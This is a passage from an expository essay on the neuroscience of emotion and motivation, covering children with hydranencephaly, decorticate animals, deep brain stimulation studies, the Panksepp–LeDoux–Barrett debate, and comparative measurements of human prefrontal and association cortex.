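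Merker wanted to see such children outside a hospital. In February 2003 he joined an internet group for their parents and carers, where he read more than 26,000 messages and saved about 1,200. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families, whose children were between ten months and five years old, and recorded four hours of video.

The children smiled and laughed when pleased, and fussed, arched their backs or cried when they disliked something. A familiar adult could get a child to smile, then giggle, then become very excited. The children responded differently to familiar people than to strangers, and preferred particular toys, tunes or videos. Despite severe physical disability, some took the initiative, for instance by kicking hanging trinkets to make a noise or pressing a switch to start a favourite toy.

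It is uncertain how much of this depended on leftover cortex. Some tissue usually survives at the back of the brain, on the underside of the temporal lobes, and along the midline as far forward as the medial frontal cortex, though it may be scarred or disconnected from the thalamus. Merker argues that this tissue explains little, because visual cortex often survives while auditory cortex rarely does, yet these children generally hear better than they see. His argument is good for the senses but weaker for emotion, because the surviving midline tissue can include cortex that connects directly to the PAG, and a working remnant there might affect how a child expresses pleasure or distress.

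One older case avoids this problem. In 1926 the neurologist Eduard Gamper described a girl born without cerebral hemispheres and filmed her behaviour. She could smile, even though a post-mortem examination found no neural tissue above her thalamus, and the thalamus itself had not been functional.

Merker points out that these children smile and laugh as other humans do, and differently from other apes. He concludes that the human brainstem is itself "specifically human". If he is right, the children are evidence that subcortical circuits can produce emotional behaviour in humans as they do in rats, but also that at least the outward expression of those circuits has changed since our ancestors split from the other apes.

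The reports are much weaker evidence than the rat experiments. Shewmon's group described four children, and Merker met only a handful. Parents wrote the messages, and Merker chose which to keep. Nobody compared the children with a control group or had observers rate the videos without knowing the diagnosis. The children also had good care and had survived a dangerous first year, so they were probably among the more capable. Despite these limits, a few clear cases would be enough to show that a child can laugh and show preferences without most of the cortex, but the limits matter a great deal when judging how normal the child's motivation is.

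A smile also does not establish a feeling. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, in *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?*, accepts that the children express emotions and preferences but says it is hard to tell whether they have experiences, since they cannot report any. He suggests checking whether they have distinct sleep phases like REM and non-REM sleep. Finding these phases would count as evidence of experience for someone who already links them to experience.

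### Could the young brain have reorganised itself?

A developing brain can adapt to early damage, an ability known as plasticity. Perhaps the cortex normally runs emotional behaviour, and lower structures take over only when it is missing from the start. Mind Matters (2026), an advocacy site, reports that the Yale neuroscientist Steven Novella offered plasticity as a large part of the explanation for what children with hydranencephaly can do. Shewmon's group had also suggested that the children's brainstem and thalamus might have adapted. Merker thinks no such explanation is needed, because the children do what one would expect from experiments on other mammals.

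If early reorganisation explains the behaviour, animals that lose their cortex as adults should not show it. But Merker reports that experimental animals display the same broad range of behaviour, including feeding, defence and exploration, whether surgeons removed the cortex soon after birth or in adulthood. Bard's cats raged as soon as the anaesthetic wore off, which left almost no time for the brain to rewire. Stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus also produces coherent emotional actions in intact adults, whose brains have had no reason to reorganise.

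The evidence on learning is mixed. According to Merker, recovered decorticate rats match normal rats on several learning tests. But Thompson switched off the cortex for a few hours with a potassium chloride solution and found that animals needed almost eight times as many trials to learn. Either the tasks differed in how much they needed the cortex, or animals partly compensate when they have time to recover. Thompson's animals did still learn, and subcortical learning seemed to take place alongside cortical learning when the cortex was working.

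Plasticity is therefore a poor explanation for the basic emotional actions of rats and cats, though it may account for some of their skill. It is harder to rule out in humans. Adults who lose most of the cortex on both sides typically enter a persistent vegetative state, in which they are awake at times but show no sign of awareness. That is what one would expect if the children's brains had reorganised.

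Merker has another explanation for the adults. Many brainstem circuits normally receive input from the cortex, and suddenly losing that input disrupts them, whereas a brainstem that develops without it never comes to rely on it. Injuries that destroy an adult's cortex, such as a long interruption of oxygen, can also damage deeper structures. Both explanations fit the contrast between children and adults, and no ethical experiment could distinguish between them.

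Diagnosis can also obscure the evidence. *Medical aspects of the persistent vegetative state*, a medical task force's statement, lists severe congenital malformations of the nervous system among the causes. Merker complains that doctors routinely diagnose children with hydranencephaly as vegetative because they lack a cortex, without properly examining their behavior. Doctors who do this assume that a child without a cortex cannot be conscious, when the children's behavior could help settle whether that is true.

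### Rats, cats, monkeys and humans

Losing the cortex appears to disable humans far more than rats or cats. A rat without a cortex can live in a group, mate and rear young. Cats that lose it in infancy also move about purposefully, mate and care for kittens, and can learn to choose between two visual patterns in a maze. Children with hydranencephaly always have movement disorders. They often have seizures and trouble regulating their temperature, and they need constant care to survive.

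Researchers have rarely removed a monkey's whole cortex, so there is little direct evidence to fill the gap between cats and humans. Travis and Woolsey did so in the 1950s, but they concentrated on how well the animals could move, so we learn little about the animals' drives from their work. The effects of smaller lesions suggest that monkeys fall between cats and humans. Losing the motor cortex on both sides leaves a rat clumsy but able to walk. The same loss severely weakens a monkey, and comparable damage in a human can cause lasting paralysis.

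Neurologists have long explained this trend by proposing that functions depend more on the cortex in larger brains, an idea sometimes called encephalisation of function. A rat's brainstem can organise its walking with little help, but the human cortex has taken on so much of the control of movement that the brainstem can no longer control it alone.

This would weaken any inference from decorticate rats to people. The rat experiments show that rats can play without a cortex, but humans might still need one to play. The comparison between species has serious flaws, however. Surgeons removed the rats' cortex cleanly, while human patients lost theirs through strokes and other injuries. Human movement is also harder, since balancing on two legs and moving the fingers separately demand more of the nervous system than walking on four feet.

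More importantly, the disabilities that increase with brain size are mostly in movement and perception. A child who cannot walk or reach cannot display most drives, even if they are present. Such children can still respond in some ways, such as laughing, crying and preferring one person to another, and in these responses they resemble the rats more than their physical disability would suggest. This is some evidence that basic pleasure and distress did not come to depend on the human cortex as skilled movement did. It provides almost no evidence about human anger, sexual desire or parental care, which nobody has been able to assess in these children.

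### How the cortex reaches the older circuits

The prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the frontal lobe, has routes to the circuits that produce emotional behaviour. In 1998 Dost Öngür, Xinhai An and Joseph Price traced one of them in macaques. They injected parts of the prefrontal cortex with dyes that travel along nerve fibres, and found where the fibres ended in the hypothalamus. The strongest projections came from areas on the inner surface of the hemispheres. In a companion study, An and colleagues found that prefrontal areas also send fibres to the PAG, and that different areas project mainly to different columns of it. The columns organise different defensive and emotional reactions, so the cortex could in principle affect one reaction without the others.

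Tracing a nerve fibre shows that two regions are connected, but not how one affects the other. The cortical neurons that send these long fibres generally excite the cells they reach, so to restrain an attack they would have to excite nearby inhibitory cells or act through another region. Lesions in monkeys also suggest that the prefrontal cortex does more than restrain emotional reactions. Butter and Snyder noticed that rhesus monkeys behaved differently in emotional situations after losing the orbitofrontal cortex, but observers at first disagreed about what had changed. Measurements of bodily arousal did not support the idea that threats now overexcited the monkeys. Butter and Snyder suggested that the lesions had disturbed the mechanisms that prepare an animal to respond appropriately to serious threats.

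Older brain systems also influence the cortex. In the 1940s Moruzzi and Magoun found that stimulating parts of the brainstem activates the whole cortex, and that damage there can put an animal into a coma. The drive to play, which does not need the cortex, may also help to train the cortex that later regulates it. *Play fighting and the development of the social brain* (2023) reports that rats deprived of normal play with their peers grow into adults with social and cognitive deficits, along with changes in neurons of the medial prefrontal cortex. *Rough and Tumble Play* proposes that juvenile play gives the prefrontal cortex more control over the lower circuits that generate behaviour and regulate emotion.

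None of this explains why humans should differ from macaques. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon proposed one explanation, which the neuroscientist Georg Striedter later developed into a general rule that a part of the brain gains connections when it grows disproportionately. This happens because a growing brain makes more neurons than it will keep, and, as Chin and colleagues describe, these compete for targets and for the chemicals that keep them alive. A larger region sends out more fibres and so connects to more of the available targets.

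Suppose, for example, that 100 fibres compete for a group of cells in the hypothalamus, and 20 of them come from the prefrontal cortex. If the prefrontal fibres double to 40 and the other 80 remain, the prefrontal cortex's share rises from a fifth to a third. This can happen without the hypothalamus changing in size or gaining a new type of cell.

Striedter's best-known example is the control of movement. In mammals with a larger neocortex, its fibres tend to reach further down the spinal cord, and in some primates many of them connect directly to the neurons that drive the muscles. This may be why damage to the motor cortex disables a human so much more than a rat. It is less certain whether the rule also holds for the fibres from prefrontal cortex to the hypothalamus and PAG. Long fibres take up space and use energy, so a bigger cortex might form most of its new connections with other parts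 of the cortex. Researchers also cannot inject tracers into living people, so they infer the paths of these fibres in humans largely from monkeys and from brain scans, which cannot follow single fibres.

If the rule holds there, evolution could have changed how people behave without rebuilding the circuits for rage or fear. The same cells might start an attack in a macaque and in a human, using the same chemicals and route to the PAG. But a human cortex could activate those cells over an insult in a letter, or inhibit them because of a punishment expected next year. The inputs to the amygdala could change in the same way. Its lateral nucleus, which receives many of the cortical signals, is unusually large in humans.

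## Human evidence and the dispute over what the shared circuits produce

People can say what they feel, so human experiments can link a brain structure to a feeling more directly than experiments on rats or cats. But surgeons place electrodes only where patients need them, and a person who can describe a feeling also has a working cortex. Researchers can therefore show more easily that a deep structure can trigger a feeling than that it can produce one by itself.

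### Stimulating deep structures

In 1999 Bejjani and colleagues in Paris described a 65-year-old woman who had electrodes implanted in her brain to treat Parkinson's disease. She had no history of psychiatric illness. One electrode contact lay in the left substantia nigra, a part of the midbrain with many dopamine cells, two millimetres below the contact that relieved her Parkinson's symptoms. Within seconds of her doctors switching the lower contact on, she looked sad. She then began to cry and said she no longer wanted to live. Her despair lifted within about 90 seconds after they switched off the current, and for a few minutes afterwards she was unusually cheerful.

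The patient's despair came and went with the current, which is good evidence that the stimulation caused it. But the midbrain may not have generated the feeling. Brain scans during stimulation showed changes in several other regions, including the orbitofrontal cortex, so the current could have produced the despair by changing activity there.

Such reactions are also rare. Barrett and Lindquist, in *Corrections to Panksepp (2008)*, point out that doctors often treat Parkinson's disease by stimulating the subthalamic nucleus, just above the substantia nigra. Only a few published studies mention depression during this treatment, and in those it affected 5–10% of patients. Other patients became manic. This is a good reason to doubt that the subthalamic nucleus is a centre for despair. But the Paris contact was below that nucleus, and a similar case from 2008 also involved the substantia nigra.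 If two millimetres can separate relief from despair, an average across patients could hide an effect that is consistent at one spot. Doctors cannot ethically search for that spot, because doing so would mean making more patients suicidal.

Stimulation can also produce pleasant states. The medial forebrain bundle, which carries much of the SEEKING system in rats, has become an experimental target for treating depression. In 2013 Schlaepfer, Coenen and colleagues in Germany stimulated a branch of it in seven patients whose depression had resisted other treatments. During the operation, the patients became more interested in their surroundings when the current came on. Six later met the usual standard for a response to treatment.

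In a follow-up trial with 16 patients, the team left the current off in a randomly chosen group for the first two months. Both groups improved during those months, which the team attributed partly to inserting the electrodes. Half the patients were in remission after a year of stimulation, but by then there was no untreated group for comparison. The sudden interest during surgery is more informative here, because it resembles the same pathway's effect in rats. However, Panksepp had worked with Coenen on the anatomy of this pathway, so the team knew what Panksepp's theory predicted.

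A much larger set of stimulations gave less consistent results. *Of Mice and Men* (Barrett, Lindquist and colleagues, 2007) describes work by Halgren and colleagues, who stimulated the temporal lobe, including the amygdala, 3,495 times in 36 patients. Only 267 stimulations produced any mental response. Patients reported fear, anger, tension or nervousness 35 times (1% of stimulations), and all of these reports came from eight people. Stimulating the same site produced different experiences in different patients, and the patient's personality predicted the type of experience better than the electrode's position did.

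These results count strongly against a simple map of emotions in the temporal lobe. They count less against Panksepp's theory, because he located the core of his systems lower in the brain, in the hypothalamus and PAG. In *Neurologizing the Psychology of Affects* (2007), he says that the amygdala is not a prime site for evoking feelings with electrical stimulation. He cites other patients in whom stimulating deeper sites caused panic or mirthful laughter.

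Panksepp argued that currents produce feelings mainly when applied below the cortex, partly because he had noticed only very mild effects on his mood when most of his own neocortex was magnetically stimulated. But magnetic stimulation mainly reaches cortex close to the skull, and electrodes can produce stronger effects. In 1998 Fried and colleagues stimulated part of the frontal cortex in a 16-year-old girl with epilepsy. She laughed, felt amused, and said that whatever she was looking at was funny. Sudden feelings can therefore follow stimulation of either the cortex or the structures below it.

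### Panic without an amygdala

In a study published in 2013, Feinstein and colleagues tested three people with a rare genetic disease that had destroyed the amygdala on both sides. One of them, known as S.M., had no fear of snakes, spiders or haunted houses. The three each took a breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which causes a brief feeling of suffocation. All three panicked, compared with three of 12 healthy volunteers. S.M. said it was the first fear she had felt since childhood.

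The researchers had expected less fear, because earlier work in mice suggested that the amygdala detects carbon dioxide and helps produce the fearful response to it. But the patients panicked, which showed that a person can feel intense fear without an amygdala. The amygdala seems to matter more for recognising danger in the outside world and learning to expect it. Before inhaling the carbon dioxide, the patients lacked the bodily signs of anticipation that the researchers saw in volunteers who went on to panic.

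The experiment does not show where in the brain the panic arose. The brainstem detects carbon dioxide in the blood, but the cortex may also have been involved. There were only three patients, two of them identical twins, and their brains may have adapted over years of illness.

An imaging study by Mobbs and colleagues in 2007 linked felt fear to the PAG. Volunteers tried to escape a virtual predator that chased them through a maze and could give them a painful shock. While the predator was far away, activity was greater in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. As the predator closed in, activity shifted towards the PAG, especially when the volunteers expected a stronger shock. PAG activity was also higher in people who reported more dread.

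This fits the animal experiments, in which the PAG organises defence against immediate danger. But a person who dreads a shock is also preparing to escape and bracing for pain, and either could explain the PAG activity. The human PAG is also only a few millimetres across, so this kind of scan gives little evidence of which of its columns was active.

### A puff of air in humans and mice

Karl Deisseroth's laboratory at Stanford directly compared humans and mice in *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience* (Kauvar, Richman and Liu, 2025), using brief puffs of air to the eye. Deisseroth told Michigan Public (2025) that the team wanted a stimulus that would cause a negative emotion without pain.

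The first experiment involved four healthy adults. Each received a ketamine infusion on one visit and salt water on the other, in random order, 10 to 14 days apart. Neither the volunteers nor the staff who tested them knew which infusion was which. The volunteers received 40 puffs per session. They blinked at once, then kept their eyes partly closed for longer, and they called the puffs unpleasant when given salt water. With ketamine, they still noticed the puffs and still blinked, but the later squint shrank and the puffs bothered them much less, and one person found them entertaining.

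Five mice showed the same two stages, and ketamine again reduced the later squint but not the blink. When the puffs came in quick succession, the mice's squint grew from one puff to the next and faded slowly after the last. A lasting bad mood should affect other behavior besides squinting, and in a separate test, a series of puffs also made mice less keen to seek a reward for a while.

The team then recorded brain activity in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. They also recorded from thousands of single neurons in ten mice. In both species, a fast signal spread across much of the brain after each puff, and a slower signal followed. Ketamine left the fast signal largely intact but reduced the slower one.

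The researchers could explain the effect in mice by changing one number in a simple model, the time constant τ. In the model, each puff raises a signal, which then decays so that the fraction left after *t* seconds is e^(−*t*/τ). If the puffs come three seconds apart and τ is ten seconds, about 74% of the signal remains when the next puff arrives, so the effects build up. If τ is one second, only 5% remains, and the effects barely build up. Ketamine appeared to shorten τ.

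The human recordings come from seven of the sixteen patients who took the puff test. The team excluded two who had received ketamine in a different way, then kept only those whose late squint shrank significantly with ketamine and recovered afterwards. The researchers had reason for this rule, since some patients took an epilepsy drug that can weaken ketamine's effects. But because the seven were chosen for showing the effect, their behaviour cannot count as independent evidence that ketamine reduces the squint, and the brain results may not hold for people who respond less to the drug.

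The effect may not be specific to emotion either, since ketamine also shortened the mice's brain responses to a neutral tone. According to Stanford University (2025), Deisseroth argued that evolution would probably have discarded a pattern of activity that did not help animals survive, so one that persists in both species could be important. That is plausible, but the pattern might be important because it reflects a general ability to sustain a signal, which supports memory and perception as well as emotion.

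In mice, neurons in the PAG tended to respond briefly, while activity lasted longer in the frontal cortex and some parts of the thalamus. This difference is the most interesting result for the dispute about feelings. Suppressing the part of the thalamus that relays touch signals from the eye to the cortex reduced the late squint relative to the blink. So the forebrain contributes to this response even in mice. The human analysis did not include the hypothalamus or PAG, and an annoying puff of air may not strongly activate any of Panksepp's seven systems.

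### Does a subcortical circuit produce the feeling?

Panksepp held that the shared circuits produce feelings as well as behaviour. The abstract of his 2008 paper *Cognitive Conceptualism* describes raw affect as an aspect of arousal in the networks that drive instinctive emotional behaviour. On this view, a mammal whose FEAR circuit is fully active is afraid, even if it cannot think about its fear.

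Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist at New York University, disagrees, although his experiments on rats helped to map how the amygdala learns about threats. In 2012 he proposed calling such systems "survival circuits". In his view, they detect threats, food or mates and organise a response, but need not produce any feeling. He argues that conscious fear arises when networks in the cortex represent that one is in danger, using signals from the survival circuits along with memories and knowledge about oneself. He and the philosopher Richard Brown set out a detailed version of this theory in 2017.

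LeDoux's best argument is that defensive responses can occur without felt fear. When researchers flash a threatening picture too briefly for people to see, it can still activate the amygdala and make their palms sweat, yet they report no fear. If the circuit produced the feeling, they should have felt fear along with the response. A supporter of Panksepp can reply that a brief picture arouses the system only weakly, and that Panksepp placed the core of FEAR outside the amygdala. This reply works for mild threats, but it would fail if researchers found someone who felt nothing despite strong activity in the hypothalamus and PAG and a full defensive reaction.

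LeDoux also cites anxiety drugs, which companies have long tested by checking whether they make rats less timid. Drugs that pass this test often do little for patients' anxiety. He suggests that they change the survival circuits but leave the conscious feeling largely unchanged. The drugs might also fail because the tests are poor models of human anxiety, or because the circuits differ between species. Neither explanation requires feelings to come from the cortex.

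Panksepp asked how any theory that places feelings in the cortex could explain why the most effective sites for morphine reward lie so deep in the brain. He also cited brain scans that Damasio and colleagues made as people relived events that had made them sad, happy, angry or afraid. Subcortical regions became more active during strong feelings, while blood flow fell in many areas of the neocortex. But LeDoux can accept that deep sites trigger feelings most easily, since he thinks they supply signals that the cortex uses. Some cortical regions, such as the insula, also responded to emotion in the scans, so the fall in other areas does not rule out the cortex as the source of feelings.

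Panksepp noted that people with extensive damage to the core of the brain, from the PAG up to the anterior cingulate, become emotionally unresponsive and stop speaking or moving of their own accord. This seems to support his view, but Barrett and colleagues replied that such damage is disastrous for conscious life in general. Emotion could therefore depend on these regions without being produced by them.

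Children born with almost no cortex are the hardest case for LeDoux to explain, because they laugh and cry in appropriate situations. But they cannot report feelings, and LeDoux would attribute their behaviour to survival circuits. Adults who can report feelings nearly always have the cortical networks that he considers necessary. The human evidence therefore does not decide between him and Panksepp.

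### Does each emotion have its own circuit?

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett raises a different objection. She doubts that fear, anger and sadness are natural kinds, categories that exist whether or not anyone recognises them. In her account, the brain continually produces core affect, a state that is more or less pleasant and more or less agitated. An emotion results when people interpret this state using a concept they have learned, such as "fear". Barrett and colleagues compare this with colour. Light varies continuously in wavelength, but people see separate bands of red and yellow, which the researchers attribute partly to the concepts in language.

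In 2006 Barrett reviewed human studies of faces, bodies and brain scans, and found no consistent pattern for each emotion, with the same emotion often looking different from one occasion to the next. Panksepp answered in 2007 that she had ignored the best evidence, which comes from stimulating animals' brains. He thought scans were badly suited to the problem because people must lie still, strong emotions are hard to produce in a scanner, and the relevant circuits are small and tangled together. He preferred positron emission tomography (PET), which records activity over minutes, to functional MRI, which is faster. Barrett and colleagues replied that both methods suit the study of emotion, including in the brainstem. Even if Panksepp was right about the limits of scanning, those limits only explain why the circuits might be hard to see and are not evidence that they exist.

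Barrett's group then challenged the stimulation experiments, using a 1973 review by Elliot Valenstein. Electrodes in what seemed to be the same place often produced different behaviour in different animals. In one experiment, stimulating a rat's hypothalamus made it eat food pellets, but it ignored the same food ground into a mash. When the researchers took the pellets away, the rat drank or gnawed wood instead. A hungry rat would have eaten the mash, so the current had not simply made the animal hungry.

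Panksepp denied that Valenstein's results contradicted him. His reply is reasonable for this experiment, because a general urge like SEEKING could lead a rat to eat, drink or gnaw depending on what was available. It is harder to reconcile his theory with Valenstein's report that many stimulated animals showed no specific behaviour, even when the electrodes were carefully placed. The imprecision of electrodes may explain some of this. If so, specialised circuits could still exist, though not necessarily the seven Panksepp listed.

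Panksepp's best argument against core affect was that animals need more than two kinds of feeling. Hunger and thirst are both unpleasant, but an animal that could not tell them apart would not know whether to look for food or water. He also cited drugs that relieve some kinds of distress more than others. Low doses of opioids calm an animal separated from its companions but do less for fear, while benzodiazepines such as diazepam reduce fear more than separation distress. Early studies in people found that diazepam-like drugs helped general anxiety and a different drug, imipramine, helped panic attacks.

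The human drug evidence has become less clear-cut since then. Doctors now treat panic disorder with some benzodiazepines, and use the same antidepressants for panic and general anxiety. The argument from hunger is stronger, and Barrett's position allows for part of it. She and her colleagues say that many different brain states may underlie pleasant and unpleasant feelings. But the more these states differ in what they make an animal do, the closer her theory comes to one with separate motivational systems.

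Barrett's group also accused Panksepp of relying on MacLean's triune brain. Panksepp replied that he did not believe in a linear ladder of evolution. Yet *The Role of Nature and Nurture for Individual Differences* (Montag, Hahn and colleagues, 2016), which Panksepp co-authored, still placed his systems in MacLean's "old-mammalian" and "reptilian" areas. Barrett was right about MacLean's influence, but the stimulation results do not depend on his scheme.

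Barrett and Lindquist disagree with Panksepp about what animals do less than it first appears. They accept that deep stimulation can make animals approach or avoid things, but take this as evidence of affect, not of a particular emotion. In *Jaak Panksepp*, a note to her later book, Barrett accuses him of encouraging people to read human emotions into growling dogs and hissing cats. But she treats core affect as a basic mammalian system, so she is closer to Panksepp than LeDoux is on whether a rat can feel bad.

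### What this means for human motivation

Panksepp, LeDoux and Barrett all accept that mammals inherit circuits for behaviour such as defence, feeding and mating. In their reply to Panksepp, Barrett and colleagues say that specific circuits underlie the sexual and parental behaviour he assigned to LUST and CARE, but they question whether those circuits produce distinct feelings. They are more sceptical about PLAY, which they say has no well-established circuit, and RAGE, which they think covers too many different behaviours.

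The claim that human motivation changed little could be true even if Panksepp is wrong about feelings, because a circuit can motivate an animal whether or not it also produces an experience. Montag and colleagues even call the seven emotions "survival systems", which is close to LeDoux's term. If LeDoux is right, a human and a rat could share a circuit for escaping predators while only the human consciously feels afraid.

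LeDoux's theory still allows for new human motives, because people act on their feelings as well as on the events that cause them. Someone who believes a plane is safe may refuse to fly because she dreads the panic she felt last time. If that feeling depends on the cortex, so does the wish to avoid it, and a larger cortex would have given an old circuit a new way to influence behaviour.

Barrett and her colleagues pose a bigger challenge to the idea that people inherit a set of separate emotion circuits. They suggest that a newborn may instead inherit ways of producing core affect and learning from it. People would then acquire many of their more specific motives from their culture. For example, if two people's hearts are racing before a speech, one may understand the feeling as fear and look for a way out, while the other understands it as excitement and walks on stage. Barrett's theory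 implies that the concept helps to determine what each person tries to do. If so, learning has changed their motivation as well as their name for the feeling.

Her group also doubts that a circuit inherited from a common ancestor must work the same way in humans. They point out that damage to the PAG blocks the attacks that stimulating the hypothalamus would otherwise produce in cats, but reduces them only mildly and temporarily in rats. They expect bigger differences in humans, whose cortex has more extensive connections with the brainstem. This evidence does not show that human drives are different, since a circuit's wiring can change while its purpose stays the same.

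Barrett's account still allows for some inherited preferences. People don't have to learn a concept of suffocation or pain for it to feel bad, and the people without an amygdala panicked when they felt short of air. Her theory therefore fits a modest version of the claim, in which humans kept a set of basic likes and dislikes and learned much of the rest. Panksepp's theory fits a stronger version, which adds inherited urges to play, care for the young and stay close to companions.

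## How much the human association cortex grew

Researchers agree that humans have far more association cortex than any other primate, but disagree about whether we have more than expected for a primate with such a large brain. If we have only the expected amount, evolution may only have had to enlarge the brain as a whole, and the extra association cortex came with it. That would fit the idea that human intelligence came from having more of an existing learning system. If we have more than expected, the proportions of the cortex must also have changed in our lineage.

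### Larger, and larger than expected

Biologists usually describe allometry with the formula

V = aBᵇ

where V is the volume of a brain part, B is the volume of the whole brain, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from many species. On a graph with logarithmic scales, species that follow the rule lie on a straight line with slope b. A part with b = 1 keeps the same share of the brain at every size. If b is above 1, the part's share rises as brains get bigger, and if b is below 1, its share falls.

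If a brain triples in size, a part with b = 1.2 grows 3.7-fold (3 to the power 1.2), so its share of the brain rises by a quarter. A part with b = 0.7 grows only 2.2-fold, and its share falls by 28%. Both parts are as large as the rule predicts, so neither needed special selection to reach its size.

Barton and Venditti (2013), in *Human frontal lobes are not relatively large*, argue that the human brain should be judged against this scaling line because unscaled measures give absurd results. Scientific American's *Gorillas Agree* explains that, by such measures, llamas have more frontal cortex than macaques, and sea lions have more than baboons.

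However, a part that lies exactly on the line can still matter a great deal, because an animal thinks with all its brain tissue, including the amount the formula predicts. Distance from the line is evidence about how a brain evolved, but only indirect evidence about what it can do.

### Counting neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues count neurons by turning brain tissue into a liquid in which the cells' nuclei float freely. They stain the nuclei to tell neurons from other cells and count them in small samples. Between 2006 and 2009 the group published these figures:

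| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex | Cortex's share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion | 19% |
| Rhesus macaque | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion | 27% |
| Mouse | 71 million | 14 million | 19% |

The human cortex has nine to ten times as many neurons as the macaque's. The gap between humans and other great apes is much smaller. Editage's *Total number of cortical neurons distinguishes the human brain*, a summary of the group's later work, gives 9 billion cortical neurons for gorillas and orangutans. The human count depends on the method, and *Length of the Neurogenic Period* (2021) cites other counts of 21 to 26 billion.

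The cortex makes up about 80% of the human brain's mass but holds only about a fifth of its neurons, no larger a share than in a mouse. Most of the others are very small cells in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. So the cortex was not the only part of the brain that grew.

Humans have so many neurons partly because we are primates. Sansalone and colleagues compared 201 species of mammals, birds and reptiles and found that the number of neurons rises most steeply with body size in primates, according to *Evolutionary Pathways in Brain Morphology, Development, and Behavior in the Primate Lineage* (2026).

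### Where the surface expanded

*Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates* (Donahue, Glasser and colleagues, 2018) measured the cortex in brain scans of 60 humans, 29 chimpanzees and 19 macaques. The human cortex had an average surface area of 1,843 square centimetres, about three times the chimpanzee average of 599 and nearly ten times the macaque average of 193.

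The best-known map of this growth is in *Similar patterns of cortical expansion during human development and evolution* (2010), by Jason Hill and colleagues, who compared a macaque's right hemisphere with an average human one. According to Chin and colleagues, the map uses 23 landmarks, places that researchers believe correspond in the two species. A computer stretched one surface to fit the other between these landmarks and calculated how much larger each patch is in humans. The primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes arrive, expanded as little as twofold. Parts of the frontal, temporal and parietal association cortex expanded twentyfold or more, about twice the average for the whole surface.

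The map's accuracy depends on how well human areas are matched to macaque ones. If humans had an area with no counterpart in macaques, the software would still stretch some piece of macaque cortex over it and record a huge expansion there. Donahue and colleagues advise caution for this reason, and because the software allowed local distortions with no good biological basis. Their team included David Van Essen, who had also worked on the map.

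Chimpanzees are closer relatives, so their cortex should be easier to match with ours. *Genetic mapping and evolutionary analysis of human-expanded cognitive networks* (2019) compared 29 chimpanzees with 30 humans and found the same broad pattern. In humans, the orbital part of the inferior frontal cortex was 4.0 times as large and the right inferior parietal lobe 3.7 times as large, but the strip that contains the primary motor cortex was only 1.3 times as large. The lingual gyrus, which processes vision, was 2.9 times as large, so the greatest growth was not limited to association cortex.

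The primary visual and motor areas also grew in our lineage, but much more slowly than the cortex around them. In the scans that Donahue and colleagues measured, the primary visual cortex had a volume of 14.0 cubic centimetres in humans and 7.5 in chimpanzees, and the primary motor cortex had a volume of 11.2 in humans and 8.1 in chimpanzees. Some accounts exaggerate this difference in growth. CARTA's *Association Cortex Size*, which draws mainly on anatomical work from 1912 and 1968, puts the basic sensory and motor areas at about the same absolute size in humans and apes.

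Hill and colleagues also found that the regions that grew most in evolution tend to grow most in childhood. They compared 12 newborns with 12 adults. A newborn's cortex has a third of the adult surface area, and parts of the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes then expand nearly twice as much as the slowest-growing regions. The researchers suggested that these areas might benefit from being immature at birth because experience could then shape them more. Being immature at birth might also simply save resources before birth for regions that a baby needs to survive. If experience is the reason, the regions that grew most in evolution depend heavily on learning, as the division into learning and steering subsystems would suggest.

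### Where does the prefrontal cortex end?

Researchers have argued most about the prefrontal cortex, which helps people plan and restrain their impulses. Much of the argument comes from its rear boundary, where it gradually gives way to areas that control movement.

In the early twentieth century, the German anatomist Korbinian Brodmann drew the boundary between the prefrontal and motor areas by examining their layers of cells under a microscope. The areas he classed as prefrontal have a visible layer of small, densely packed neurons, known as layer 4, which the motor areas lack. *The prefrontal cortex* (2023) gives his figures for the prefrontal share of the cortical surface: 29% in humans, 17% in chimpanzees and 11.5% in rhesus macaques.

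Donahue and colleagues tried three boundaries for the prefrontal cortex on the same scans. The conservative boundary included frontal areas with at least a faint layer 4, except those that control eye movements. The liberal boundary added neighbouring areas that take part in thinking but lack this layer. They had too little information to draw the liberal boundary in chimpanzees. The third boundary, a common shortcut, included everything in front of the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres between the hemispheres. It is easy to find in any primate, but it misses more of the prefrontal cortex in humans than in other species because ours extends further back.

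Gabi, Neves, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2016), in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*, used the corpus callosum as the boundary of the prefrontal region. They cut one hemisphere from each of eight primate species into slices two millimetres thick and counted the cells. The prefrontal region contained about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and the other primates.

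The estimates vary a great deal with the boundary and with what the researchers measured:

| Source | Boundary | Measure | Human | Chimpanzee | Macaque | Human share ÷ macaque share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The prefrontal cortex* | Brodmann's cell layers | Surface area | 29% | 17% | 11.5% | 2.5 |
| Donahue and colleagues | Liberal | Grey matter | 26% | – | 14% | 1.9 |
| Donahue and colleagues | Conservative | Grey matter | 21% | 17% | 13% | 1.6 |
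| Donahue and colleagues | Corpus callosum | Grey matter | 15% | 14% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Gabi and colleagues | Corpus callosum | Grey matter | 10% | – | 7.6% | 1.3 |
| Gabi and colleagues | Corpus callosum | Neurons | 8% | – | 7.35% | 1.1 |

Humans have the larger share in every row, but the difference ranges from two and a half times to almost nothing. The two more recent teams used nominally the same boundary and the same measure, yet their figures for humans differ by half. A broader boundary also greatly changes the neuron count. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) cites a study that counted areas that prepare movements as prefrontal. In that study, the frontal lobe holds 34% of cortical neurons and the prefrontal cortex holds 85% of those, or about 29% of the total.

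The corpus callosum is a poor boundary here because its error is largest in the species whose enlargement is in dispute. This weakens the finding that prefrontal neurons make up a constant 8%. The eight hemispheres also don't show how much individuals vary. On the other hand, with the conservative boundary our share is only 21%, compared with the chimpanzee's 17%, which is not a dramatic reorganisation.

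### Neurons, branches and fibres

A part of the brain can also gain volume without gaining neurons at the same rate. An earlier count, *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* (2013), found that the region in front of the corpus callosum contained 10.0% of the human cortex's grey matter but only 7.6% of its neurons, so the neurons there are more widely spaced than average.

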